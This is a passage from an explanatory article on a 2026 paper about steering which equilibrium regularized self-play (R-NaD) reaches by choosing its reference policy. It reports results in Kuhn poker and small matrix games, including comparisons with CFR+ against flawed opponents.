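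There is also no settled definition of the closest equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, the target is 0.201 if every information state has equal weight. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) instead weights the states by how often play reaches them. That weighting gives a target of 0.216, which is further from R-NaD's result.

### Choosing the equilibrium on purpose

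The steering experiments use the first reference to target a particular equilibrium. Across five games, R-NaD ended within 0.007 of the target probability on average, with a median NashConv of 5 × 10⁻⁵. When the policy started at one equilibrium and the reference at another, the policy moved to the reference's equilibrium.

This recipe requires knowing an equilibrium in advance, which nobody does in a large game. Rougher references gave less predictable results. In Kuhn poker, a reference that favoured cautious play led to a bluffing frequency of 0.115, while the closest equilibrium was at 0.029. Keeping a non-equilibrium reference fixed left a NashConv of 0.08 to 0.25, which is the ordinary equilibrium shift.

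Large steps also made the selected equilibrium vary between runs, even though NashConv stayed low. In matching pennies with a safe action, runs with a step size of 1 reached a median NashConv of 0.0007, but the probability of the safe action varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With a step size of 0.25, all runs agreed. These programs fitted each new policy approximately, and the conserved quantity suggests that the errors could matter because a moving reference absorbs them and nothing pulls the policy back to where it started. A single run with a low NashConv is therefore poor evidence of which equilibrium a method tends to reach.

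### Whether the choice matters

All equilibria earn the same against a best response, so the choice of equilibrium matters only when the opponent makes mistakes. Leal compared the R-NaD and CFR+ policies against opponents who fold or call too often. In Kuhn poker, the R-NaD policy did better against all 25 flawed opponents, by at most 0.018 per game. The largest gain is small in absolute terms but about a third of the game's value of 1/18.

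In the matrix games, the largest differences were between 0.003 and 0.008, and neither policy was always better. In the 3×2 game, CFR+ did better against 17 of the 25 opponents, so maximum entropy is not generally the safer choice.
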